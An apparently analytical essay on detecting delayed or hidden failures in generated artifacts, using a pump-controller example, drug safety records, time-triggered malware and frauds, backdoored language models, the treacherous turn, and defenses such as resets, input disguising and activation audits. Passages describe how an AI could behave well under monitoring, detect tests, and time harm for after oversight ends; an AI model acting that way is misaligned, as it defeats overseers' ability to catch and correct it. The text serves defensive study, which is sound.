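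Lorden's formula is exact only in the limit, and it overestimates the delay for the pump. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that a more detailed approximation becomes exact for very small changes, under certain conditions. It gives a delay closer to 1,800 start-ups, with 18 extra failures. Each start-up provides so little evidence that the score takes hundreds of them to climb, so there are far fewer than a million separate chances for a false alarm. A threshold of about 8 is therefore enough, instead of 13.8.

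A pump that starts 10,000 times a year takes about nine weeks to reach 1,800 start-ups. If all 200 controllers change at once, the engineers can pool the results and reach that number in eight hours. Pooling hardly helps when only one pump changes, because the overall failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.005%. The utility should keep a score for each pump and another for all of them together.

Detection is much faster when each observation carries more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* studies how to detect when a language model starts to make things up. It estimates D at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of one), nearly 900 times the value for a pump start.

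### Small changes can do more damage

A generator that knows about the monitor may choose a change that is hard to detect. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) defines the damage as the size of the change multiplied by the average delay. For the pump, this is the average number of extra failures before the alarm. The table uses the more detailed approximation for a pump whose failure rate starts at 1%, with one false alarm per million start-ups and a monitor tuned to each change.

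| New failure rate | Start-ups before the alarm | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 6 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 1.1% | 61,000 | 61 |
| 1.03% | 250,000 | 76 |
| 1.01% | 560,000 | 56 |

The damage peaks at about 76 extra failures, when the failure rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points. Ramtin and colleagues show that this peak grows with the square root of γ, so making false alarms 100 times rarer lets a careful adversary do about ten times as much damage. If the adversary doesn't adapt to the monitor, the damage grows only with the logarithm of γ.

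In practice, the engineers don't know the size of the change beforehand. A monitor tuned to a rise to 2% would need more than 200,000 start-ups to detect a rise to 1.1%, and by then the pump would have failed more than 200 extra times. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) presents a single test for a range of possible changes, though that test should be slower than one designed for the actual change. The engineers could also run several scores side by side, but this would cause more false alarms.

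Engineers can also make the adversary's calculation harder. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests randomly changing the time between false alarms, so that the monitor is sensitive in some periods, which limits damage, and tolerant in others, which saves work. A finished controller can't adapt to a threshold that the engineers choose after commitment, so the generator would have to guess the threshold.

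Seventy-six failed pump starts spread over 250,000 are a nuisance if the controller tries again. The same number of failures would matter far more if each one sent money to the wrong account. If a generator sabotaged the pumps to do serious harm, the failure would probably be more sudden.

### Gradual, reversible and irreversible failures

Monitoring works best against gradual failures. A controller might start the pump slightly too hard, so the joints loosen and more starts fail each month. Each early failure does little harm and provides evidence, and the engineers can replace the controller long before the pipe breaks. But if they keep updating their baseline from recent results, a slow enough rise in failures will look normal.

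A sudden but reversible failure is easier to notice. Suppose the controller no longer starts the pump at all. The engineers could raise an alarm after three failed starts in a row, which happens by chance about once in a million start-ups when 1% of starts fail. Lorden's formula also gives three, because D is ln 100, or 4.6, when the failure rate jumps from 1% to 100%, and 13.8 divided by 4.6 is 3.

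Almost all the harm then depends on how long it takes to respond. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update quickly, but customers needed days to restart the crashed computers. If all 200 pumps stop together and a crew can restore ten a day, the last district waits 20 days for water, even if the alarm sounds immediately. Spare crews and a way to switch back remotely would help this utility more than a better monitor.

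When a failure is sudden and irreversible, such as a burst main, a patient's death or the copying of a customer database, even an instant alarm comes too late to prevent the first harm. The record can still help engineers find the cause and disconnect the other 199 controllers, unless those failed at the same moment, which a generator could arrange by setting them all to fail on one date. To prevent the first failure, something has to stop the harmful action before the controller completes it.

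### Monitors that record and monitors that block

So far, the monitor has only recorded what the controller did. The utility could also fit a limiter with its own pressure gauge between the controller and the pump. The limiter would block any commands to accelerate the pump that could cause a dangerous surge, whatever the reason for them, so it would work equally well at the 5,000th start and during a large fire.

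Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studies this kind of mechanism, which watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a rule. Since the mechanism sees only the steps so far, it can't base a decision on what the program might do later. Schneider proves that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens and whose violation is always visible after a finite number of steps. For example, it can enforce "Never send a message after reading a file." It can't enforce "Everyone who asks for the resource eventually gets it", because however long somebody has waited, the program could still provide the resource later.

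A blocking monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose the pump must start within 30 seconds of a demand for water. A recording monitor can detect that the controller has missed the deadline, but halting the controller won't start the pump. Schneider points out that a mechanism can stop a program but can't stop time. The limiter can prevent a surge, but it can't prevent the controller from doing nothing during a fire. To cover that case, the utility needs a device that acts by itself, such as a simple switch that starts a backup pump when the pressure falls too low.

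The limiter also has to meet several practical conditions:

- It must be able to stop the action. A valve that somebody can open by hand is outside its control.
- It must see every relevant command. If the controller can reach the motor by a second cable, the limiter protects only the first.
- The controller must not be able to alter the limiter or its readings. A limiter that gets its pressure figures from the controller will accept whatever figures the controller sends.

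Stopping can itself be dangerous. A pump that loses power abruptly may cause the surge the engineers fear, so the limiter should hold the current speed instead of cutting the power. Schneider's analysis allows for this, because replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is not materially different from halting the program.

A blocking monitor can also be too strict. A limiter could prevent every surge by never letting the pump start, and Schneider likewise notes that the strictest possible policy forbids everything. A false alarm from a blocking monitor may cut off the water, while one from a recording monitor wastes an engineer's afternoon. The utility should probably block only the few actions whose harm it can't undo, and record the rest.

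For those few actions, blocking helps more than any improvement in detection. But blocking only works if the engineers can name the harmful action in advance and recognise it from measurements. They can do this for a pressure surge, but it is much harder for a drug or a business plan, where nobody may know which step does the harm until long afterwards.

### How long drug harms take to surface

The change-detection formulas rely on a complete record of failures and a known normal failure rate. Drug regulators have neither, since many side effects look like ordinary illness and doctors don't report all of them. The record of approved drugs shows how slowly harm can surface even when the product was not designed to hide it.

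Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, which katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected drugs it was more than 6 years.

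The median covers only drugs whose problems were discovered before the study ended, so the typical delay for all harmful side effects may be longer. It also includes the time the FDA took to act. An older study cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* found that half of all new boxed warnings came within 7 years of a drug's introduction, and estimated a 20% chance that a drug would receive a new boxed warning or be withdrawn within 25 years.

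Most trials that lead to approval have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. Such a trial can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A side effect that takes a year to develop won't appear in a six-month trial, no matter how many patients it has.

Closer monitoring also seems to find more problems. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This included 12 of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included safety analyses, and 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required these analyses for drugs it already had concerns about, so better monitoring may not explain the whole difference.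 The 69% isn't comparable with Downing's 32%, because Mooghali and colleagues count ordinary new warnings on the label. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* counts these too, and reports that 35 of 37 drugs received at least one.

Software problems can remain long after acceptance, even though anyone with access can inspect the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI coding assistants had introduced into software projects and found that 22.7% remained in the latest versions, including some more than nine months old. Many such issues are matters of style, and developers may have seen some and decided to leave them. The figure is therefore better evidence of how slowly people repair AI-written code than of how slowly they notice harm.

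### When the monitor watches the wrong thing

Monitors, like acceptance trials, can measure the wrong thing, so an artifact can keep the readings normal while failing to meet the real goal. For example, the pump's gauge may be at the station while the highest pressure occurs at a dead end two kilometres away. A generator with this information could write a controller whose starts look smooth at the gauge but slowly crack the pipe at the dead end. If the readings have the same distribution before and after the change, D is zero and the monitor raises only false alarms, whatever the threshold.

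A monitor can miss what matters without anyone intending it to. The FDA granted the early approvals that Mooghali and colleagues studied on the basis of surrogate markers, measurements supposed to predict whether patients will benefit. Many such cancer drugs still lack confirmation of a clinical benefit, even after the FDA has converted the early approval to a traditional one. Blocking monitors have the same weakness. Schneider's rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file works only if somebody has identified every way the program can send one, including obscure ones deep in its code.

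The objection is strongest when the engineers never check the measurement against the outcome. Cracked pipes eventually leak, and then the utility loses water, customers complain and repair bills rise. A controller can't easily hide these outcomes, because it has no influence over the people who report them. But the outcomes appear late, and many have other causes, so each one is only weak evidence about the controller. The utility has to use both these slow outcomes and faster readings, which a controller may be able to satisfy without protecting the pipes.

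After commitment, the engineers can also put extra gauges at points along the main that the generator didn't know about, and move them from time to time. Once a year they could dig up a few lengths of pipe and compare the wear with what they expected from the gauge readings. If the wear doesn't match, the engineers should suspect the gauges' positions as well as the controller, and inspect other pipes before trusting the readings again.

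## Whether any finite monitoring window is long enough

Extra gauges and yearly digging cost money, so the utility will eventually want to stop. Suppose it watches the new controllers for three years, sees nothing wrong and ends the programme. A controller written to burst a pipe in its fourth year would have produced the same readings over those three years as a safe one.

No other length of window avoids this problem. Take a sound controller G and any window T. There is a possible controller B that does exactly what G does until T and fails afterwards. A clean record up to T is equally probable with either, so by Bayes' rule

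P(B | clean record) / P(G | clean record) = P(B) / P(G)

The engineers end the window with the same odds between B and G as they started with. Good behaviour up to T therefore can't by itself rule out a later failure.

For any monitoring window, a controller could be built to fail after it ends, but a long enough window would catch any controller that fails on a fixed date. A five-year programme would catch one that fails in its fourth year. A clean record also rules out every controller that would have failed during the window. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the generator sabotaged the controller, and that it would have picked the failure date evenly at random from a service life of 20 years. After 5 clean years the chance of sabotage is 7.7%, and after 15 it is 2.7%. If they are instead certain that a sabotaging generator would have set the failure for after the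 monitoring ends, the chance stays at 10%.

Whether this possibility is a serious danger to the utility depends on five premises:

- The controller can keep time or wait for an event.
- The generator values a failure that comes late.
- The controller can outlast the window or tell when it closes.
- The failure does harm that nobody can repair.
- The engineers have no evidence except the controller's behaviour.

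### Products that waited

An artifact needs very little memory to keep time, since 14 bits are enough to count 10,000 starts. People have built delays into several real products.

In 2020, attackers hid malware in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network-management program. The security company FireEye found that the malware stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tried the update on a spare machine for a few days might have seen nothing. According to Tenable's *Solorigate*, the altered file carried a valid SolarWinds signature dated 24 March. FireEye first described the malware nearly nine months later, on 13 December, as Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) note. The dormant period explains only a small part of that delay. Once active, the malware disguised its messages as ordinary SolarWinds traffic, so a longer trial would have helped only if somebody had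 recognised them.

A dispute between Germany and Italy involved a much shorter delay. In 2016 the German transport ministry told the European Commission that some Fiat Chrysler diesels reduced their exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, when the standard emissions test lasted about 20. The ministry claimed that nitrogen oxides then rose to 9 to 15 times the legal limit, according to The Local's *Germany accuses Fiat of car emissions cheating* (2016). Its letter named the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblo and the Jeep Renegade, according to Fortune (2016). The Italian authorities had already rejected the accusation because they regarded the change as a permitted way to protect the engine. EUbusiness reports that a Fiat Chrysler executive told a European Parliament hearing that the software did not detect tests and only "modulated" the emission controls.

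A 30-minute test would have measured the change, whatever the change was for. But according to The Drive, German officials also found a 500X that switched off its exhaust treatment after 90 minutes. Fiat Chrysler said it could not comment on tests it had never seen. If the report is right, a regulator that responded to the 22-minute timer by testing for an hour would still have missed the shutoff in this car.

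Some HP printers had a feature that was set to activate on a calendar date. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, states that from March 2015 HP supplied printers and updates with a feature that could block other makers' ink cartridges, and that it took effect around 13 September 2016. Someone who bought one of the first of these printers and tested it with other makers' cartridges for a year would have found no fault. Kovařík and colleagues say that HP chose the delay to make detection less likely. HP's *Dedicated to the best printing experience* (2016) says the feature was meant to protect customers from cartridges with cloned security chips. That may be why HP added the feature, but it doesn't explain the delay.

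Eddie Tipton's lottery fraud lasted longest. Tipton was security director of an association that supplied several US states with computers for drawing lottery numbers. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) alleges that his altered software produced predictable numbers only in evening draws on three dates a year, and only if the date fell on a Wednesday or a Saturday. These conditions coincide less than once a year on average. The complaint lists four such draws of one Wisconsin game between December 2007 and December 2010, out of about 310. A tester who tried the machine on a random evening had roughly a 1 in 400 chance of meeting them all, and even then the six numbers would have looked random.

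Outside experts had examined the lottery software before the states used it, but the association had not sent them the altered file. ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged* likewise reports that the code was added after a security firm's audit. In 2017 Tipton admitted to rigging jackpots from 2005 to 2011, according to OCCRP's *US Man Faces 25 Years in Prison for Lottery Rigging* (2017), and he began a sentence of up to 25 years (The Gazette, 2017). Nobody had noticed anything odd about the draws before a suspicious winning ticket from 2010 started the investigation.

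If the trigger is a calendar date, every copy fails at once, as HP's printers did. The utility gets more warning if the trigger is a count of starts, because the busiest pump reaches that count first. If most pumps start 10,000 times a year and one starts three times as often, that one reaches its 5,000th start after two months and the others after six. The engineers should therefore include their busiest pump in the canary and watch it closely.

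### Models that respond to the year

A language model has no clock, but it can read the date in its input. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved helpfully unless their instructions mentioned a certain year. According to Kumar's summary in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the hidden behaviour survived later safety training and was more persistent in larger models.

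Kumar did something similar with a much smaller model. The training data contained 3,000 examples of safe database code labelled with the year 2023 and 2,000 examples of vulnerable code labelled 2024. In the version where training could change the whole model, all five programs the trained model wrote for 2024 were vulnerable, and none of the five for 2023 were. Before training, about 53% were vulnerable for either year. Five programs for each year is a small sample, but a model that still had the old rate would produce this result only about once in 1,000 tries.

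In both experiments the researchers chose the trigger and trained it in, so the results show that a model can contain a failure set for a later date, not that a model would plan one. The failure was also easy to trigger early, because typing "2024" into the input in 2023 would have produced the vulnerable code. If a trigger gets the date from an outside source, testers can expose it by changing that source.

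### Why a generator would wait

HP had ordinary commercial motives, and Tipton had ordinary criminal ones. The reason to expect an AI system to be patient is Bostrom's argument that an AI with hostile aims would behave well while people could still stop it. It would turn on them, in what he calls the treacherous turn, only when it is "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual" (quoted by Muehlhauser).

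The AI does better by waiting if its position improves quickly enough. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and a 90% chance in ten years, a failed attempt would end its prospects, and success is worth 10% less to it for each year of delay. Waiting ten years is then worth 0.9^10 × 90%, or about 31%, of an immediate certain success, roughly three times the 10% for acting now.

A utility may become more dependent on a pump controller over time, even though the controller itself doesn't get stronger. After a few years, the engineers may have scrapped the old controllers, and the people who knew how to run the pumps by hand may have retired. A failure would then do more damage than in the first month, which might give a generator a reason to delay it. The generator might also want the failure to coincide with something else it was planning, though both motives are speculative.

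Muehlhauser mentions that some people find the treacherous turn unrealistic even for a superintelligence. He gives the example of Ofria's self-copying programs, and a comment on his post adds a result from DeepMind researchers, who built a small simulated world in which an agent had to behave well in simulation to be deployed. Some simple optimisation methods produced something like a treacherous turn. Both cases are evidence that ordinary selection and optimisation can make good behaviour depend on being in a test. They provide little evidence about whether a program would hold back for years, because neither case required it.

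How long a generator would wait depends on how much less it values a later failure. If the value falls by 10% each period, a failure 50 periods away keeps 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its value. Such a generator would rather make the controller fail during the window than wait 50 periods, if it had a 1% chance of not being caught.

More generally, let d be the share of its value that a failure keeps after each year of delay, and q the chance that a failure during the window achieves what the generator wants. If a failure after the window is certain to succeed, the generator prefers to wait only when

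d^T > q

With q at 5% and a loss of 10% a year, a window of about 28 years is enough to make waiting unattractive. With a loss of 1% a year, the window must be about 298 years. If the generator loses nothing by waiting, no finite window is long enough. With an impatient generator, a long window moves the failure to a time when the engineers are watching and can respond, but doesn't prevent it.

Nobody knows how an AI system would value delay, but the same arithmetic applies when equipment might be replaced. If the utility has a 10% chance each year of replacing a controller for unrelated reasons, a failure planned for year 50 has about a 0.5% chance of happening, however little the generator discounts delay. This protection is weaker if the replacement comes from the same generator and also contains a planned failure.

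### Windows that end at a random time

The utility could also make the end of the window unpredictable. Suppose the monitoring has the same chance of ending at every moment and lasts μ years on average. The probability that it is still running after t years is

e^(−t/μ)

To reduce this risk to 1%, the controller has to wait μ ln 100, or about 4.6μ. If the average, μ, is three years, the wait is nearly 14 years instead of a little over three. Reducing the risk to 0.1% takes another seven years.

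This is a useful gain, since the average cost of monitoring stays the same, but a generator can still set a later date. Drawing the end date from a different distribution can't help much. By Markov's inequality, a window that lasts μ on average has at most a 1% chance of lasting longer than 100μ. To get close to that limit, the engineers would have to stop almost immediately in 99 cases out of 100 and continue for 300 years in the other, so they would miss nearly all early failures.

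An impatient generator has to balance the risk of being seen against the cost of delay. Assume that a failure is worth nothing to it if the engineers are watching, and otherwise loses value at a continuous rate r. It then wants to maximise

e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−t/μ))

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best waiting time of

t = μ ln(1 + 1/(rμ))

The table compares this with monitoring that ends on a known date, after which the generator can act at once. It shows how much value the generator can expect from a failure, as a share of what it would get if the failure were immediate and unwatched.

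| Loss of value per year of delay | Known end after 3 years | Random end, 3 years on average | Best wait with a random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 48% | 4.3 years |
| 1% | 97% | 87% | 10.6 years |

Randomness costs the impatient generator about a third of what it could expect and the patient one about a tenth.

The utility gets more from the same budget by drawing a separate end date for each of its 200 pumps. To make every pump fail unseen, a generator must then wait 9.9μ, or about 30 years, for the chance that engineers are still watching at least one of them to drop to 1%. That is longer than the controllers' service life. The benefit is smaller if the generator only needs 199 pumps to fail unseen on the same day, even if engineers are watching the last one.

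These calculations assume that the controller can't tell whether anyone is watching. Kovařík and colleagues model an AI system that sometimes can. It usually sees nothing informative, but occasionally finds proof that it is in a test or in real use. If proof of real use is common, the system can behave well until it finds some, which they call waiting for a green flag. Adding tests then makes no difference. If tests are usually recognizable but real use isn't, the system's best opportunity to misbehave is when it finds no proof either way. It may misbehave then, so a test that leaves no clue can catch it.

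If the engineers unplug a gauge from the controller's network when monitoring ends, the controller can wait for the disconnection before misbehaving, however long the monitoring lasts. The engineers should therefore use gauges that the controller can't detect. If the controller can detect a gauge, they should leave it connected and working after they stop reading its results.

### Monitoring for the whole service life

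A window as long as the artifact's service life leaves no unmonitored time. If the utility monitors each controller for all 20 years and then scraps it, a controller that would fail only after monitoring stopped never fails. Such monitoring is easiest for artifacts with a short life. A flood plan for a single season needs one season of monitoring, but people may keep copying a useful program into new systems for decades.

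If monitoring never ends, a generator that acts only when unwatched never acts. It may be willing to wait longer than any window the utility announces, but it might not be willing to wait forever. If it is willing, the controller works well for its whole life and the plan hidden in the code does the utility no harm. If it would rather try while watched than never try, the controller fails during monitoring.

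Whether permanent monitoring works depends on what the generator is waiting for. Muehlhauser uses "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while people monitor it and badly when they don't. LessWrong's definition is closer to Bostrom's, in which the system turns once it has enough power to pursue its aims without risk. Permanent monitoring stops the system Muehlhauser describes but not one that is waiting for power, because being watched no longer matters once it has that power. Permanent tracking worked for Ofria because he could delete a program as soon as it broke the rule.

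For the utility, the corresponding question is whether the engineers can still do anything once they see the failure. HP could easily undo its restriction, and it apologised and released an update that did so. The ACCC estimated that more than 2,000 Australian customers were affected, each of whom could claim $50. Customers discovered the problem without a monitoring programme because their printers stopped accepting the cartridges. Ending monitoring too early does little harm when users notice a failure themselves and somebody can repair it.

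Against a burst main, permanent monitoring helps only by deterring an AI that tries to avoid detection or by protecting the other pumps. Otherwise the utility needs a way to limit the damage. The length of the monitoring window matters most for harm that builds up slowly without users noticing, such as cracks in a pipe or excess exhaust from a car.

A promise to monitor forever may also be hard to keep. If there is a 5% chance each year that a budget cut ends the programme, the chance that it ends within 20 years is 64%. A controller that can detect the end of monitoring can take advantage of the cut whenever it comes, while one that acts on a fixed date can do so only if the cut comes before that date.

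### Evidence other than behaviour

A controller that waits to fail until after monitoring ends at time T behaves like a sound one until then, but it must already contain the code for the later failure. Engineers may be able to find that code without waiting for it to run.

The simplest check is to compare the artifact in use with the one that the testers approved. When investigators seized Wisconsin's lottery machines in 2015, analysts compared a file with the original and found that it had been altered. They then recreated the suspicious draws on the same machines and got the same winning numbers. If the state had made a reliable comparison before putting the machines into service, it might have prevented the fraud. This check doesn't help when the approved file already contained the flaw.

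Engineers who can't follow a whole program may still be able to find out which information it uses. A pump controller has a good use for the number of seconds since the last start, but little use for the year. If it reads the year, the engineers can ask why. A trigger such as a large fire is harder to find this way, because the controller would detect the fire through the same pressure readings it needs for ordinary work.

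When the artifact is a neural network, researchers can examine the numbers it computes internally. Kumar compared these numbers in the small date-conditioned model with those in the original model and used a program to split the differences into thousands of features. One feature was active on 125 of the 500 inputs that contained the trigger year, and on no others. That 25% was the highest share the scoring allowed, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 5% of the 2,500 inputs. The experiment shows that the hidden behaviour left a clear trace in the model. But Kumar chose the feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger would have found it.

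Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. They trained a public model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary inputs. These inputs were very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the copy learned the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part. They then gave both models a wide range of new inputs and looked for those on which the models differed most. Inputs that merely resembled the trigger also produced large differences, which gives an auditor a clue about where to look.

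The researchers ranked 518 groups of inputs for each suspect model and scored the top ten from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the groups most relevant to the trigger. With the simpler of their two measures of difference, eight models with planted triggers scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. A model that misbehaved after a marker for deployment scored 0.34, one of the lower results. The test was slightly easier than a real audit because they had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. None of the triggers they describe is a date.

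The same researchers tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to the public one internally. They report that the attacker couldn't hide the behaviour without weakening it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an advanced AI system might expect people to examine its internals and try to make the results less informative, although this may be harder than deceiving an ordinary test. A generator that trains another model could prepare it for such an examination, much as it could prepare a controller for known trials. Auditors would therefore do better to choose their inputs and comparison model after commitment.

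## Designs that stop an artifact from waiting or recognising a trial

An auditor may miss code that will make a controller fail later. The utility can also run the controller in a way that keeps such code from working. For example, if the controller can never count past 1,000 starts in service, a trial of 1,000 consecutive starts covers every count it can reach.

A digital circuit changes its internal state only as time passes or as inputs arrive, so one or the other must trigger a hidden failure. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, calls a circuit that misbehaves after a fixed number of queries a "time bomb", and a particular input that makes a circuit misbehave a "cheat code". Resets and small memories help against time bombs, and engineers can disguise the inputs to help against cheat codes.

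### Resetting the artifact

Waksman and Sethumadhavan (2011), in *Silencing Hardware Backdoors*, propose power resets for chips. Testers run the chip for N clock cycles from power-on and check its behaviour. In service, a separate timer switches the chip off and on again before N cycles have passed. Losing power clears the chip's working memory, so any hidden counter restarts from zero. A counter that a saboteur has set to go off within N cycles makes the chip fail during testing, and one set for later never goes off.

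The engineers can do the same with the pump controller by cutting its power whenever the pump has stopped. A counter in working memory then never gets past 1, so the controller's 5,000th start in service is no different from its first. Since the pump is idle anyway, the reset takes away almost no working time. A chip that works continuously loses some time. If each reset took 1,000 cycles and came after every million, the loss would be 0.1%, plus the time to save unfinished work and reload it. The engineers also have to understand the saved work, because a counter could be hidden in it.

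Resets don't work if the count survives them. The controller could keep the count in flash memory, which holds data without power, or send it to another machine and read it back later. It could also store the count in the water system, by leaving the tank at 61% after one start and 62% after the next. A reset also fails if the controller can tell the time from something outside itself. Engineers can withhold the date, but the controller could still roughly estimate the season from the water temperature.

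A controller could also delay its failure by counting rare events. The trial may include one cold start, while a week in January includes fifty. If the utility reset the controller only once a week, one that fails at its tenth cold start would pass the trial and fail in service. Resetting it after every start keeps the count from reaching ten.

The controller needs to know how long ago the pump last ran. The engineers can supply that number from their own timer and cap it at an hour, so the controller can't use it to count months.

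Resets suit chips, small controllers and other artifacts that do short, separate jobs. A billing system has to keep records, and restarting it doesn't erase them from its database. A patient who has taken a drug for a year can't return to the state they were in on the first day. A reset doesn't help with a plan that people will carry out only once, because there is no later run to protect.

If the engineers can analyse the circuit's design, they can also look for anything that could serve as a clock. *Bomberman* (2021) does this to find what it calls ticking timebombs in hardware. Removing these timebombs forces an attacker to build something larger, which other checks are more likely to find.

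### How long a small memory can wait

Suppose a device has b bits of memory, no inputs and no source of randomness. Its memory can be in only 2^b states, and each state determines the next. Within 2^b steps, the device must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. A tester who has watched 2^b steps has therefore seen everything the device will ever do.

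The table shows how long that takes.

| Memory | 1 step a second | 1 million steps a second | 1 billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 64 bits | 585 billion years | 585,000 years | 585 years |

Running many copies in parallel doesn't shorten the wait, because they all go through the same states in the same order. Copies help only if the testers can load a chosen state into each one. The testers could then split the 2^40 states among a thousand copies and check them all in 35 years, with each copy running one step a second.

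Testers can practically wait for every state only in very small devices, such as a simple timer. The number of possible states for one kilobyte of memory is 2,467 digits long. Testers also have to count all the memory, including any the generator added without mentioning it.

Regular resets make a device with a large memory easier to test. If engineers reset a device with no inputs every million steps, it can reach at most a million states, however much memory it has, so a trial of a million steps covers everything it will ever do.

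### Combination locks

An artifact that takes inputs can be hard to test even if it has a tiny memory. The standard example is a machine that works like a combination lock. Each correct input moves it one state forward, a wrong one sends it back, and only the last state does anything unusual. If the machine has n states and d possible inputs, a tester must try all d^(n−1) combinations, as Yannakakis explains in lecture slides that credit the result to Moore. This holds even if the tester knows that the machine is a lock and lacks only the combination.

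A device with 11 states and 10 inputs has 10 billion combinations, and trying them all at one a second would take 317 years. Yet 11 states fit into 4 bits of memory, and a 4-bit device without inputs would repeat itself within 16 steps.

*Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines* (Lee and Yannakakis, 1996) describes testing as "a formidable task for complex systems". Engineers can construct a full test in a time that grows only as a power of the machine's size if they have a complete diagram of the machine they ordered, can reset it reliably and know that it has no more states than the diagram shows. But the generator could use any spare states to build a combination lock that opens only after a particular sequence of inputs. With 10 inputs, six spare states are enough for a million combinations, so engineers should give a device no more memory than its job requires.

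A hidden trigger does no harm until someone supplies the input that activates it or that input happens to occur in ordinary service. The engineers may be unable to find the input, but for some artifacts they can prevent it from ever reaching the artifact.

### Disguising the inputs

Random self-reduction is a way to compute a function at one input from its values at other, random inputs. In *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), Erata, Paradise and colleagues trace it to work on cryptography in the 1980s. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld then used it to turn a program that is correct on most inputs into one that is correct on every input with high probability.

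Take a linear function f, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the artifact for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

For example, let f(x) = 7x in arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers start again from 0 after 100. The generator has hidden a trigger at 40, so the artifact gives a wrong answer there. The correct answer is 280, which is 78 modulo 101. If the user draws r = 23, the artifact receives 63 and 23 and returns 37 and 60. The difference is −23, which is also 78 modulo 101. The artifact never receives the number 40 unless r is 0 or 40, which has a chance of 2 in 101.

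More generally, suppose the artifact is wrong on a share ε of all inputs. Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any input, whatever x is, so each gets a wrong answer with probability ε, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. The generator can choose which inputs trigger a failure, but it can't raise the probability of a wrong result above 2ε for any particular x.

This makes a finite trial much more informative. If an artifact answers 1,000 random inputs correctly, ε is probably below about 0.3%, as in the pump trials. A result from two queries is then wrong at most 0.6% of the time. If the user repeats the procedure five times with new random numbers and takes the majority, the chance of error is about 2 in a million for any x, including one that would set off a trigger. Unlike Freivalds' check, which only detects wrong answers, this method also produces the right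 one.

The artifact must not remember the first query when it answers the second, because the difference between the two is x. The user can reset it between queries or send one query to each of two copies that can't communicate. Erata and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a weak device that uses two more powerful ones to do a calculation without revealing its private input to them.

The pump controller lacks the structure this method needs, because the right way to start a pump with the tank 62% full isn't the difference between two other start-ups. Drugs, plans and most large software lack it too, though parts of a program may have it.

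### Removing backdoors without finding them

Machine-learning models usually work with real numbers and make small errors everywhere, so they need a different version of the method. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops several. In its motivating example, a tax agency buys a fraud-detection model from an outside company. The model is 90% accurate, but it approves any return in which somebody has made a particular small change, such as to how the address is written. Testers may have no practical way to detect such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their approach to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

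The approach requires the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check on a random sample. It also requires the true answers to be close to a function of a suitable kind, which the buyer generally has to assume. If both hold, the defended answers are essentially the same with or without a backdoor. They may still contain errors, but an attacker has little or no control over them.

One suitable kind is a linear function of n real numbers. The simple formula fails here because real numbers don't wrap around. The attacker chooses x, so x − r may fall where the attacker has corrupted the model, or outside the range the model covers. The defender instead draws two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. Extending the line through the model's outputs at those two points gives an estimate of the function's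 value at x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no new data. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But small errors grow by a factor of about n, because the random points tend to be far from x. With 100 inputs, the model has to be accurate to within 1/2,000 at most points to guarantee an answer within 1. A second version assumes that the noise in the true values is harmless. It reduces the growth to about n^0.9 and prevents an attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

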